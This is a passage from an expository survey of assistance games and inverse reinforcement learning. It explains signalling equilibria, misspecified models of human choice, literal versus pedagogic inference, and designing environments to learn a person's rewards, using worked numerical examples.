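Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, work out this second problem exactly. In their example, a person and a machine are building a shape out of four blocks. Two are already stacked, the person will place the third, and the machine will place the last. One possible target needs both remaining blocks at the side. The other, which I'll call the mixed shape, needs one at the side and one on top.

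A person acting alone would have to place a side block for the first target, but for the mixed shape she could place either block first.

Suppose the machine starts with a probability of 0.25 that she wants both blocks at the side, and she does. She places one there. That had probability 1 under the true target and 0.5 under the other, so Bayes' rule gives:

P(both at the side) = (0.25 × 1) / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

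The machine still assigns a higher probability to the mixed shape than to her target, so it puts the last block on top. If she had placed her block on top, she would have ruled out her target, so no move gets her the shape she wants. Assuming that she is more rational doesn't help, because the machine's probability for her target is at most 0.4 even if it assumes she is perfectly rational. The same failure occurs whenever the machine's initial probability for her target is below a third.

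One round of best replies removes the limit. If she wanted the mixed shape and knew how this machine reasons, she would place her block on top, since that leaves no doubt. A machine that expects her to think this way can take a side block as proof that she wants both at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one such round gives an optimal pair of policies whenever the best signals for different goals do not overlap and signalling does not reduce her reward. This result does not cover the paperclip example, because her signal there reduces her reward by 0.02.

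The proof relies on her noticing an advantage that may be very small. With an initial probability of 0.25, the machine she imagines would nearly always build the mixed shape, whichever block she placed. Only its occasional random errors make one placement better than the other. As those errors become rarer, her precision has to grow exponentially for the signal to stay clear.

### People who do not choose perfectly

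The original solution to a CIRL game is optimal only if the person always takes the best action. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relaxed this requirement and made the games much faster to solve.

The coordinator described above has to choose among all the rules it could give her, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of possible objectives. With three actions and six objectives, there are 3⁶ = 729 rules, and the machine's own three actions bring the total to 2,187 options in every round. But a planner that works backwards from the end of the game has already calculated how the machine will respond to each of her possible actions. Since she knows θ, the planner can calculate what each action is worth to her and predict her choice. It then has to compare only the machine's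 three actions.

The prediction can use any rule that calculates each action's probability from its value, including rules like the Boltzmann rule, under which she doesn't always take the best action. These values take the machine's future responses into account, so she can still teach, but imperfectly.

Malik and colleagues tested their method on a cooking game in which the machine isn't told which recipe the person wants. With three recipes and two ingredients, the older exact method took 395 seconds and theirs took 0.11 seconds. The older method ran out of memory with four or more recipes, while theirs solved the six-recipe game in about 0.3 seconds.

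In one version she wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or a soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes), and the machine begins by preparing meat. Her optimal policy is to prepare tomatoes if she wants soup and to do nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were alone, but here the machine can infer from it that she doesn't want soup. The CIRL pair always made the right recipe, whereas a machine using IRL with a person who ignored it failed up to half the time.

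Teaching also helped when the simulated person made mistakes. When she taught, the pair succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, even if she chose noisily, averaged over the models of her used to train the machine. When she did not teach, they succeeded about 70 per cent of the time if she was rational and about 40 per cent if she was not. A small pilot study gave some encouraging signs that real people teach too. The machine still needs an accurate model of how her choices depend on the value of each option, and the method assumes that she can anticipate the machine's responses.

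### Does she know what she wants?

CIRL also assumes that the person knows θ. Stuart Armstrong objects to this in *Learning "known" information when the information is not actually known*. He thinks people have a collection of partial models, each with clear preferences in familiar situations, and that any true reward function would have to be put together from them. Suppose a machine asks someone what she really wants, and she answers "money" and confirms that she is sure. If the machine assumes that she knows her reward function, it may start maximising her money. If it assumes that she has only partial models, it will ask about cases where she has money without the things she associates with it, such as being rich but unable to buy anything and despised by everyone.

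A CIRL machine could ask about such cases as well, if it were uncertain enough, so the disaster is not inevitable. But her confident answers may remove the uncertainty that would have prompted the questions. Cooperation could make this worse. Someone who knew θ and wanted to teach it would mention the exceptions, so the machine would take her silence as evidence that there are none.

The definition also keeps θ fixed. Suppose the café-goer has preferred A for a year and then starts to prefer B just as strongly. A machine that adds up her visits as in the earlier calculation will need about another year to bring its probability back to 0.5. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the real problem involves several people, changing rewards and much hidden information, and that he regards assistance games mainly as a tool for analysis.

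### Agreeing on a code

An optimal pair of policies is the best the human and the robot can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program both players in reality, and leave the coordination problem for later work.

The office-supplies game shows why this matters. Suppose the machine reads the signals backwards, so that it makes 90 staples when she makes two paperclips. If she wants only staples (θ = 0) and knows about the reversal, she makes two paperclips, which are worth nothing to her, and the machine makes 90 staples. The total value is 90, compared with 92 under the ordinary code, and neither player can gain by switching alone. But if she uses the ordinary code while the machine uses the reversed one, she makes two staples, it makes 90 paperclips, and the total value is only 2.

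*The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) finds the same weakness in a related game, where a person directs a machine's choices while she is still learning which option is best. Policies that treat her actions purely as messages can learn as fast as possible, but they can do arbitrarily badly if the machine decodes her messages differently from how she encodes them. A technical note, *general cooperative inverse rl convergence*, proves under a strong assumption about how teachable the machine is that the players approach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing policy alone. The reversed code is also a Nash equilibrium, and the note acknowledges that its result is not very strong.

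Lazarski and Fernández Fisac offer a natural starting point for agreement, since both players can imagine what the human would do if she were alone and build their code from that. They compare it to a Schelling focal point, a solution that people converge on because it stands out, such as noon for a meeting with no agreed time. Both players still have to reason the same number of steps from that starting point, and the human has to know what the machine believed beforehand.

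### Learning a code by playing

Two players might also learn a code through experience. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first efficient algorithms guaranteed to do this reasonably well. In each of T rounds, the person sees her current preference and acts, then the machine sees her action and responds. The machine then sees the reward, which it cannot do in CIRL.

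They measure success by assistance regret. In its basic form, this is the total reward from the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, minus the total that the players earned. Their guarantees use a lower target, about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of the best total. Against that target, the regret of their first pair of algorithms over T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If constants are also ignored, the bound on that average is 0.1 after 10,000 rounds.

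Her algorithm plans for both players and rarely changes the plan, which the machine doesn't see. For each action she might take, the machine runs a separate trial-and-error learner to find the response that currently earns the most reward. Whenever she changes the plan, the machine has to relearn how to respond to her actions, and this relearning accounts for most of the regret.

A second pair of algorithms avoids the relearning and reduces regret to about the square root of T, or 0.01 per round after 10,000 rounds. No algorithm can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors. Before play, she and the machine agree on a mapping from sequences of her actions to policies for the machine, and on a random string of actions to use as a signal. When the plan changes, she plays the signal and then the sequence for the machine's new policy. If she has two actions and there are a million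 rounds, the signal is 40 actions long, and the chance that she plays it by accident is less than one in a million. If the machine has eight possible responses, six more actions can specify its policy. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether the players could achieve the same rate without this agreement.

The 63 per cent target reflects a limit on computation. Suppose she has k actions, which serve only as signals, and each response by the machine satisfies some of her possible preferences. The machine can attach one response to each signal, so finding the best code means finding the k responses that together satisfy the most preferences. This is the maximum coverage problem. Repeatedly picking the response that satisfies the most remaining preferences always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best coverage, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing any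 more is NP-hard.

This limit also applies to the learning problem. An efficient learning algorithm that beat the 1 − 1/e factor would provide a fast way to distinguish coverage problems where some k responses satisfy every preference from those where no k responses satisfy much more than 63 per cent of them. This test would be randomised but would never report full coverage where there was none. RP is the class of problems that have fast tests of this kind, so such an algorithm would imply that RP = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

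This limit applies to the worst case, and small games such as the one with paperclips can be solved exactly. The guarantee is also narrower than CIRL, since it does not cover long interactions in which one preference stays fixed and each action changes the situation for the next. It holds only if she follows her half of the algorithm, which means planning for both players and updating the plan as her preferences change. Engineers can build a machine to follow its half, but they can't choose her policy.

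## What if the machine is wrong about how people choose?

Every method described so far infers what a person values from what she does, using an assumed rule for how she chooses. The rule may be that she always takes the best action, that she is Boltzmann-rational, or that she is teaching. If the rule is wrong, even unlimited data may not expose the error, because the machine can often find some reward function that makes her behaviour fit the wrong rule.

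### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner contains all her skill, habits and biases, and it turns any reward function into a policy, so her policy is p(R). A machine that watched her for long enough would know this policy and have to work out p and R from it.

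Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the policy alone can't settle the matter. For any policy and any reward function R, there is a planner that produces that policy when given R, namely the one that ignores R and produces the policy regardless. Suppose the café-goer goes to A every morning. All of these descriptions fit:

| How she chooses | What she wants |
|---|---|
| She picks the café she likes best | A's coffee more than B's |
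| She goes to A whatever she wants | Nothing (every reward is zero) |
| She takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To do exactly what she does (reward 1 for that, 0 for anything else) |
| She picks the café she likes least | B's coffee more than A's |

Every planner p has a perverse counterpart, like the café-goer who picks what she likes least. This counterpart, −p, does with R whatever p would do with −R. Combining −p with −R therefore gives the same policy as combining p with R in every environment, so watching her in more places does not help to tell the two pairs apart. The mornings before and after the cafés swapped premises were enough to work out that she prefers A's coffee by 1 and doesn't mind the walk, but that calculation assumed β = 1. If she instead prefers B's coffee by 1 and has β = −1, meaning that she favours the worse option, she walks east exactly as often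 as the ordinary café-goer does, both before and after the swap.

A machine that picks the wrong description can do a lot of damage. For any plan it might adopt, the shortfall from the best plan under R plus the shortfall from the best plan under −R equals the gap between the best and worst plans. The plan must therefore fall short by at least half of that gap under either R or −R. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals.

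Most of the descriptions in the table are absurd, but a preference for simple explanations does not rule them all out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Applying p to R produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. The description in which she wants nothing consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so it is about as simple as any fitting description can be.

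A realistic description also has to record which of her choices were mistakes and how large those mistakes were. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include the size of this effect for each product. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and some change their minds when pressed, which suggests that behaviour doesn't determine the answer.

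The claim that a realistic description is always more complex is a conjecture. The argument also assumes an ordinary programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer has the shortest code. But the perverse café-goer would remain a problem even if the conjecture were false. Describing her takes only two extra minus signs, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer the ordinary café-goer.

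Still, people judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and call these normative assumptions. One such assumption, that β is positive, is enough to exclude the perverse café-goer. An assumption like this can be useful without being exactly right, so it matters how much error an inference can tolerate.

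### Which errors are harmless

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) suppose that a machine has unlimited data and settles on a reward function that would produce the person's behaviour under the assumed choice rule. They compare this function with the person's true reward function by two standards. The looser one requires both functions to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

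A wrong β passes even the stricter test. If her β is 0.5 and the machine assumes 1, it infers that every reward is half its true size, and the ranking of plans stays the same. A wrong β did make the machine overconfident after a single visit to A, but with unlimited data only the scale is wrong. The wrong scale could still matter if the machine had to weigh her coffee against someone else's.

For a machine that assumes Boltzmann-rationality, a wrong β is the only error in the choice rule that passes the stricter test. Many more errors pass the looser test, which is met if the person takes every action sometimes and, in each state, takes the best action most often. Lapses and habits are therefore harmless unless they make a worse action the most common one. Someone who wants to give up smoking but usually accepts a cigarette would fail this condition.

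A machine that assumes people always choose optimally can't count on meeting either standard if that assumption is wrong in any way. Maximum causal entropy, a version of the maximum-entropy method that models people as planning ahead, meets the stricter standard only if the error is in the weight it gives to randomness.

None of these models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would at least give a similar reward function. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that there is no such guarantee. It used a distance between reward functions that is 0 if both rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. The distance can be about 0.5 or more however small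 the error in the discount factor is.

A version of their three-state example shows how this happens. Someone can go straight to work or stop at a café on the way, and she goes straight on 62 of 100 mornings. A machine that assumes β = 1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9 might infer a reward of 0.5 for going straight, 90 for walking to the café and −100 for walking on from there. The detour is then worth 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, which is 0.5 less than going straight and matches her behaviour. But if her discount factor is really 0.89, the same rewards make the detour worth 90 − 0.89 × 100 = 1, which is 0.5 more than going straight, so stopping at the café is the better choice.

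If the machine also plans with 0.9, the error cancels out and it still sends her straight to work. The mistake appears when someone corrects the discount factor or uses the rewards for another purpose. The example is also a worst case, since it takes rewards of 90 and −100 to explain a preference worth 0.5. If the machine assumed that all rewards were between −1 and 1, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor could change the value of this detour by at most 0.01. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided the limits don't exclude the true reward. They also note that published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so a correct discount factor is hard to obtain.

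A mistake about the environment can be just as misleading. Suppose the pavement is icy, and a step east is equally likely to take the café-goer straight ahead, diagonally left or diagonally right. If she values all three outcomes at 1, the step is worth 1 on average. It is also worth 1 if she values going straight at −1 and each slide at 2. A machine that doesn't know about the ice could conclude that she likes walking straight ahead when she likes sliding instead. Skalse and Abate make the same point with a slippery grid.

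They also prove that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred preferences. Someone who goes to café A on 51 mornings in 100 and someone who goes there on 49 behave almost identically but prefer different cafés. This result seems less worrying, because neither person would lose much by going to the other café, and the distance measure ignores how strong a preference is.

### Reflexes, beliefs, delays and long plans

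The formal results start from a clean list of states and actions, but real records rarely come in that form. A video of the café-goer might show her stepping back from A's door as a cyclist passes. If the software labels this as a decision to leave, the machine will treat a reflex as evidence about her taste in coffee.

People also act on less information than a machine may have. If she has forgotten the password for A's app, she will pay full price, and a machine that has the password on file may conclude that she doesn't care about the discount. To avoid this, it would have to infer both her beliefs and her preferences, and many combinations of the two can fit the same choices. Suppose B is always open and its coffee is worth 1 to her, while A's coffee is worth v and she thinks A is open with probability q. With β = 1, the log-odds that she walks to A are qv − 1. If she goes to each café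 equally often, then qv = 1. She might like both coffees equally and think A is always open, or she might like A's coffee twice as much and think A is shut half the time.

The tennis study that Rawat and Rust cite could recover players' beliefs because it took the reward as given. To recover both beliefs and reward, the machine needs something that changes one without changing the other. Suppose a sign on A's door convinced her that A was always open. She would start going there on 73 mornings in 100 if she liked its coffee twice as much, but her choices would not change if she liked both coffees equally.

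Some errors in planning are systematic, so averaging over many days doesn't remove them. Suppose someone must file a tax form by Friday. The effort of filing counts as 1 to her, and a refund worth 3 arrives on Saturday whichever day she files. She discounts hyperbolically, here by giving anything d days away a weight of 1/(1 + d). On Monday, the effort of filing at once counts as 1, while the effort of filing on Tuesday counts as only 0.5, so she waits. She makes the same choice each day until Friday, when she can't put it off any longer. The refund is then worth 1.5 to her, which is more than the effort, so she files.

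Now suppose a machine treats each day as a separate choice and considers two hypotheses, that filing is better than waiting by 1 and that waiting is better by 1. With β = 1 and even odds at the start, the probability it gives to filing being better falls to 0.02 by Thursday evening and rises only to 0.05 after she files. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work in which Owain Evans and colleagues infer a person's biases, such as hyperbolic discounting, together with the person's preferences. This can correct the mistake, but only if somebody has thought to include the relevant bias.

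Long plans make a wrong explanation of someone's behaviour hard to detect. Someone might take a packed lunch to work for two years to save for a flat. A machine that infers she loves sandwiches will predict about 500 lunches correctly and be wrong only when she buys the flat. If its records cover only a few weeks of lunches, they won't expose the error. A machine that has the right goal but a wrong model of how she budgets might predict her lunches less well.

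### What people do when they are teaching

The machine also has to infer whether the person is trying to teach it. Teaching was the better policy in the paperclip game, but that doesn't show that people teach, or how they do it. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people who were showing someone a task with people who were just doing it.

Their model of showing starts with an observer who uses Bayesian IRL and assumes that the person is just doing the task. A teacher anticipates what this observer will infer and chooses each path with probability proportional to:

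P(observer infers R | path)^α

At α = 0 she chooses paths at random, and as α grows she increasingly chooses the path that makes the true R most probable to the observer.

In the first experiment, 60 people recruited online (one later excluded for missing data) moved around a grid with three possible goals. Half of them, the "doing" group, earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The others, the "showing" group, earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. Participants could reach one goal by going right and then up, or up and then right, but going right first also looked like heading for another goal. For the two goals where the route mattered in this way, the showing group took the more informative route 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 for the doing group, even though reaching the goal by either route was enough to identify it.

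The second experiment used orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points, giving eight possible reward functions. All participants knew which colours were safe. Those showing the task also earned the points that another person would win on a different grid after watching them. The analysis covered 58 of the 60 participants. People doing the task took efficient routes, while those showing it went back and forth between several safe colours. On average, those showing the task revisited tiles 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for those doing it. Both groups won about the same number of points for themselves.

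Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard IRL program, which assumes that people are just doing the task. The program recovered the true rewards better from the paths people had made to show the task. So a machine can benefit from teaching even if it isn't designed to account for it.

### Should a machine assume that it is being taught?

A machine that does recognise teaching can learn more from the same actions. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, call this pragmatic inference, after the way listeners work out what a speaker means from what she chose to say. In their cooking game, a person wants soup but the robot thinks she wants salad. On her second turn she waits. If she had wanted salad and were trying to be helpful, she would have added spinach, so a pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup. A robot using standard IRL still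 concludes from the same actions that she wants salad.

The pragmatic inference is hard to compute because it is circular. The value of her action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the correct interpretation depends on which actions she finds valuable. Fisac and colleagues look for a pair of policies that are consistent with each other, working backwards from the end of the game. They assume she can infer what the robot currently believes. With four recipes and a simulated person with β = 5, the pragmatic robot and the person made the right meal 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent under standard IRL. At β = 1 the figures were 29 and 24 per cent, since a person who chooses so randomly can't communicate much.

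The simulated person behaved exactly as the pragmatic robot expected, but real people may not. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask what happens when the robot is wrong about how a person behaves. They call a person literal if she simply does the task and pedagogic if she acts to inform the robot. A literal robot assumes that she is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that she is pedagogic.

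Suppose a robot wants to know whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, but a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both use the pavement. Starting from even odds, a literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, sees someone on the pavement and puts the probability that grass is forbidden at 0.67, while a pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is pedagogic, becomes certain of it. If the person was literal, that certainty is unjustified, and no later evidence can undo it under Bayes' rule.

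Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings have the following order in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff, although neighbouring pairs may tie:

| Rank | Person | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pedagogic | Pedagogic |
| 2 | Pedagogic | Literal |
| 3 | Literal | Literal |
| 4 | Literal | Pedagogic |

The proof begins with a literal person and a literal robot. If the person starts teaching, the payoff can't fall, because teaching is by definition at least as good a response to the literal robot as acting literally. If the robot then switches to its best reply to her teaching, the payoff again can't fall. But if the robot interprets her actions as teaching while she is still literal, it gives up its best reply to her, so the payoff can't rise.

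Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching is therefore at least as bad as missing the teaching. But the choice between a literal and a pedagogic robot also depends on how many people teach and how much the robot gains by recognising teaching. If nearly everyone taught as the model predicts, a pedagogic robot would do better on average.

Milli and Dragan tested this on the paths from the coloured-tile experiment. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. When people were teaching, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot, but this difference was not statistically significant. The theory predicts that the pedagogic robot will do better with people who are teaching, as it did in simulations where the teachers followed the model.

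One reason seems to be that people vary. The literal model better described 89.7 per cent of the people who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70 per cent of those who were teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy dropped to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate in that simulation, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that the mixture didn't capture.

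Giving the pedagogic robot a model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour did not improve its inferences either, although this model predicted people's moves much more accurately. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that better predictions can make inferences worse. The example has two objectives and three possible demonstrations. Two of the demonstrations are each given only by people with one particular objective, so seeing either one reveals the person's objective, even if the model predicts its frequency badly. People with either objective could give the third, so the inference from it depends on how accurately the model predicts its frequency under each objective. For the example's nine observations, one model makes the data four times as probable as the other does, but gives the true objectives a lower combined probability, 0.125 compared with 0.148.

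On this evidence, a literal robot seems the safer default, and Milli and Dragan suggest making robots that are easier for people to teach. But the evidence is limited to one small grid with eight reward functions, where people thought they were teaching another person and could not see how the learner was responding. A literal robot would also have failed the person in the soup example, who was relying on it to notice what she hadn't done.

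### Learning the planner, or assuming less about it

The impossibility result applies to a machine that has only behaviour to learn from. If the machine already knows what people want in some tasks, it can learn how they choose there and apply what it learns to other tasks, assuming that people choose the same way in both. Armstrong and Mindermann cite, as a promising first attempt, an early method that starts by assuming noisy rationality and then adapts a flexible model of the planner to fit a systematically irrational agent. Such a method could be tested as in the tile experiments, where the researchers knew which tiles were safe and could therefore check whether the robot had inferred the right rewards. This check revealed a failure that was not apparent from the robot's predictions.

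Another approach assumes less. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) replaces the choice rule with a limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best. Suppose someone goes to A on 60 mornings in 100, and her mistakes lose her at most 0.1 in reward a morning on average. If A is better, she loses the difference on 40 mornings in 100, so A can be better by at most 0.25. By the same reasoning, B can be better by at most 0.17. Now suppose a second person with the same tastes goes to A on 90 mornings in 100 and loses at most 0.05 a morning on average. B can then be better by at most 0.06. The method keeps only the reward functions that satisfy both people's limits.

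Each new person can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged. The 2026 paper proves that a group of people can narrow it to reward functions that make the truly optimal policy optimal, even if nobody in the group is close to optimal. The proof requires their behaviour to cover enough of the options and the limits to be tight enough. The paper also constructs cases where the new method's error approaches zero while maximum-entropy and ranking methods remain wrong by a fixed amount. In tests on grid worlds and on fine-tuning language models, the new method did better than the methods it was compared with.

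The limits must be true. If the first person loses 0.2 a morning because A is better by 0.5, the machine has excluded the right answer. More data would not reveal the mistake, because a constant reward would still fit the data.

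## Can changing the situation or asking questions reveal more than watching?

The café-goer's choices revealed what she values when the two cafés happened to swap premises. A machine that can unlock a door, change a price or ask a question can act without waiting for such a chance. How much more it learns this way depends on what "more information" means.

### Sets, bits and outcomes

One measure of how much an experiment reveals is the size of the feasible reward set, which contains the reward functions consistent with the person's choices. If she never makes mistakes, each choice can rule out some reward functions completely, and a good experiment rules out many.

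A noisy choice rules out nothing completely, so for noisy choosers it makes more sense to count bits. If a machine gives two hypotheses the probabilities p and 1 − p, its uncertainty in bits is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 when p = 0.5 and 0 when the machine is certain. The mutual information between a person's objective and her behaviour is the average amount by which seeing the behaviour reduces the machine's uncertainty about the objective:

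I(objective; behaviour) = H before − average H after

Suppose the machine again starts with even odds that the café-goer values A above B by 1 or B above A by 1. If B is locked, a visit to A gives 0 bits of information about which she prefers. The machine then unlocks B, which is an intervention in the language of causal diagrams. With β = 1, whichever café she visits is her favourite with probability 0.73. The remaining uncertainty is H(0.73) = 0.84 bits, so the visit gives 0.16 bits. With β = 3, the probability rises to 0.95 and the visit gives 0.72 bits.

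She cares how well the machine serves her afterwards. Suppose both cafés will be open tomorrow and the machine will order for her. Without evidence, it picks the right café half the time. After it watches one visit with both cafés open and β = 1, it picks the right one 73 per cent of the time, an average gain to her of 0.23. More information can fail to improve outcomes. For example, asking whether she liked a café that has closed for good might yield a whole bit without improving any future order.

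For this reason, *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) chooses environments by outcomes. For each environment, the method finds the policy that would do best on average given the machine's current beliefs. It then calculates how much reward this policy would lose, on average, compared with the best policy if the true reward function were known, and picks the environment where the loss is largest. The loss is 0 with B locked, because there is only one café to go to, and 0.5 with both cafés open, so the machine should watch her when both are open. In the paper's example, a person in a maze avoids lava and walks to the nearest of three goals. If the maze never changed, the person would visit the same goal every time. By choosing a new maze for each of three rounds, the machine located all three goals and most of the lava.

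### Can the option to interact do any harm?

A machine that can interact can also choose only to watch. If it picks the plan with the highest expected value, adding interactive plans to its options can't lower that value. So if its model is right and interacting takes no extra time or resources, being able to interact can't make it do worse on average.

Interaction usually has drawbacks. If the drawbacks of unlocking B amount to 0.3, it isn't worth doing for one order, where it gains only 0.23. It is worth doing if the machine will order for her on ten mornings, because the same visit then gains 2.3. A machine that doesn't count some of the drawbacks, such as her irritation, will experiment too much.

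The machine also uses its own model to calculate expected values. Suppose it assumes β = 3 when her β is 0.1. It expects one visit to raise its accuracy from 50 to 95 per cent, so it gives up the 0.3 to intervene. Its accuracy actually rises to only 52.5 per cent, so it would have done better to stay passive.

The argument also assumes that she chooses the same way whether or not the machine can experiment. If she suspects that the machine will raise the price at whichever café she prefers, she may hide her preference. In that case, a machine that could only watch might learn more.

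### A machine that designs the person's environment

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a machine and a person who act at the same time and share a reward function that only the person knows. In each episode the machine first commits to a policy, and the person sees it and responds with her own. In effect, the machine designs a new single-person environment each time. For example, if the machine's actions unlock doors, its policy determines the maze she walks through.

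In the basic version, she always responds optimally, and the machine sees her complete policy after each episode. It can then apply Ng and Russell's test, the set of inequalities that every feasible reward function satisfies, using the transition probabilities that its own policy created. Each episode adds more inequalities that a reward function must satisfy, so the feasible set can't grow.

Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that for any reward function there is an ideal environment in which a person's response in a single episode determines the reward up to scale and shift. The proof assumes that the person responds optimally and that the machine can give the environment any transition probabilities.

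To see how the proof works, suppose being at home is worth 0 to her, being at B 0.4 and being at A 1. Her usual action sends her to one of the three places at random, wherever she starts, so only the next place matters to her choice. She would be indifferent between B and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of home. At home, the machine offers to swap some of her chance of the gamble for an equal chance of B, and she declines. At B, it offers the reverse swap, and she declines again. Declining both means she values B and the gamble equally, so B's value must lie exactly four tenths of the way from home's to A's. A choice at A then shows that she prefers A to home. Apart from the constant reward, which fits any behaviour, the only reward functions left are rescaled or shifted versions of the true one.

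But to design these offers, the machine already needed the figure of 0.4, which it was trying to learn. The theorem only lets it check a guess in one episode, and even that check could fail, because she is indifferent to both swaps and might have accepted one of them.

The practical algorithm doesn't need the ideal environment. It considers only non-negative rewards that add up to 1, since any reward function can be shifted and rescaled to fit without changing which policies are best. After each episode, the algorithm collects all the inequalities so far, draws random weights, and uses linear programming to find the feasible reward function with the largest weighted sum. It then finds the best pair of policies for that reward function and commits to the machine's policy from that pair. The random weights make it try different reward functions in different episodes.

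The average regret of this algorithm falls to zero if two conditions hold. First, whenever a wrong reward function leads the machine to play badly, at least one of the person's best responses must be one that function would not predict. Second, the person must break ties at random. A machine that could unlock only one café each morning would fail the first condition. The person would go to whichever café was open, so the machine could continue for years without learning which she prefers.

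Kleine Büning and colleagues tested the algorithm with simulated people in two kinds of environment. The first was a 7-by-7 maze in which the person steers a cart and the machine unlocks two of the four doors around it at each step. Only the person knows where the three rewards are. They are worth 1, 2 and 3, and each disappears once collected. The maze has 392 states, one for each pairing of the 49 positions with the 8 combinations of remaining rewards. The second kind was randomly generated, with 200 states and four actions for each player. In both, the machine's regret within a few episodes was well below that of a maximum-margin method that had seen only the person's response to the machine's initial, random policy.

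Repeat tests used a person who chose noisily (β = 10), a machine that had to estimate β, and single trajectories in place of complete policies. For comparison, a standard Bayesian method received more and more trajectories from the first environment. It improved, but the machine that kept changing the environment improved much more.

### Is it the variety or the choice?

The comparison methods learned from only one environment, so these results show that the variety the machine introduced was useful, but not that it chose its changes well. Random changes might have worked too. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates the effect of variety from the effect of choosing well.

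Their experimenter builds walls in a 10-by-10 grid and watches where a simulated agent goes. One square is worth 10 to the agent, five are worth 1 and the rest nothing. The experimenter looks for the maze that would remove the most volume from the feasible set if the agent responded in the least informative way. Checking every maze would take too long, so the experimenter compares ten random ones each round. The table gives the largest error in the estimated reward of any square, averaged over 20 simulations.

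| Environments | Largest error |
|---|---|
| The best single maze, out of 100 tried | More than 5 |
| 25 random mazes | 0.97 |
| 25 mazes chosen one at a time | 0.27 |

Most of the improvement therefore comes from varying the mazes at random, and choosing them removes nearly three quarters of the remaining error. Learning from chosen mazes also took only 16 rounds to match the result of 25 rounds with random ones. This suggests that a machine with little control over a person's circumstances may still learn a lot if they vary naturally.

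### How many experiments are enough?

An experimenter who can create any environment needs very few of them to learn an agent's values. Amin and Singh's method first finds the agent's best and worst states through two knockout tournaments, in which the agent chooses between pairs of states. For each remaining state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble on the best and worst states. The next gamble has worse odds if the agent chose to gamble and better odds if it chose to stay. Each choice halves the range in which the state's value can lie.

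The number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. With 100 states and an error of 1 per cent of the range, about 20 experiments are enough. But the agent makes a choice in every state in every experiment, so this could require 2,000 choices, which is a lot to ask of a person.

These experiments leave only the zero point and unit of the reward undetermined. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity "representational", because changing the zero point or unit would not change optimal behavior in any environment. They call ambiguity that further experiments can remove "experimental".

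*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies this problem for a machine that serves one person across many tasks. In each task, her reward is the sum of a part the machine knows, such as credit for parking a car, and a part it doesn't know, such as her concern for other drivers, which is the same in every task.

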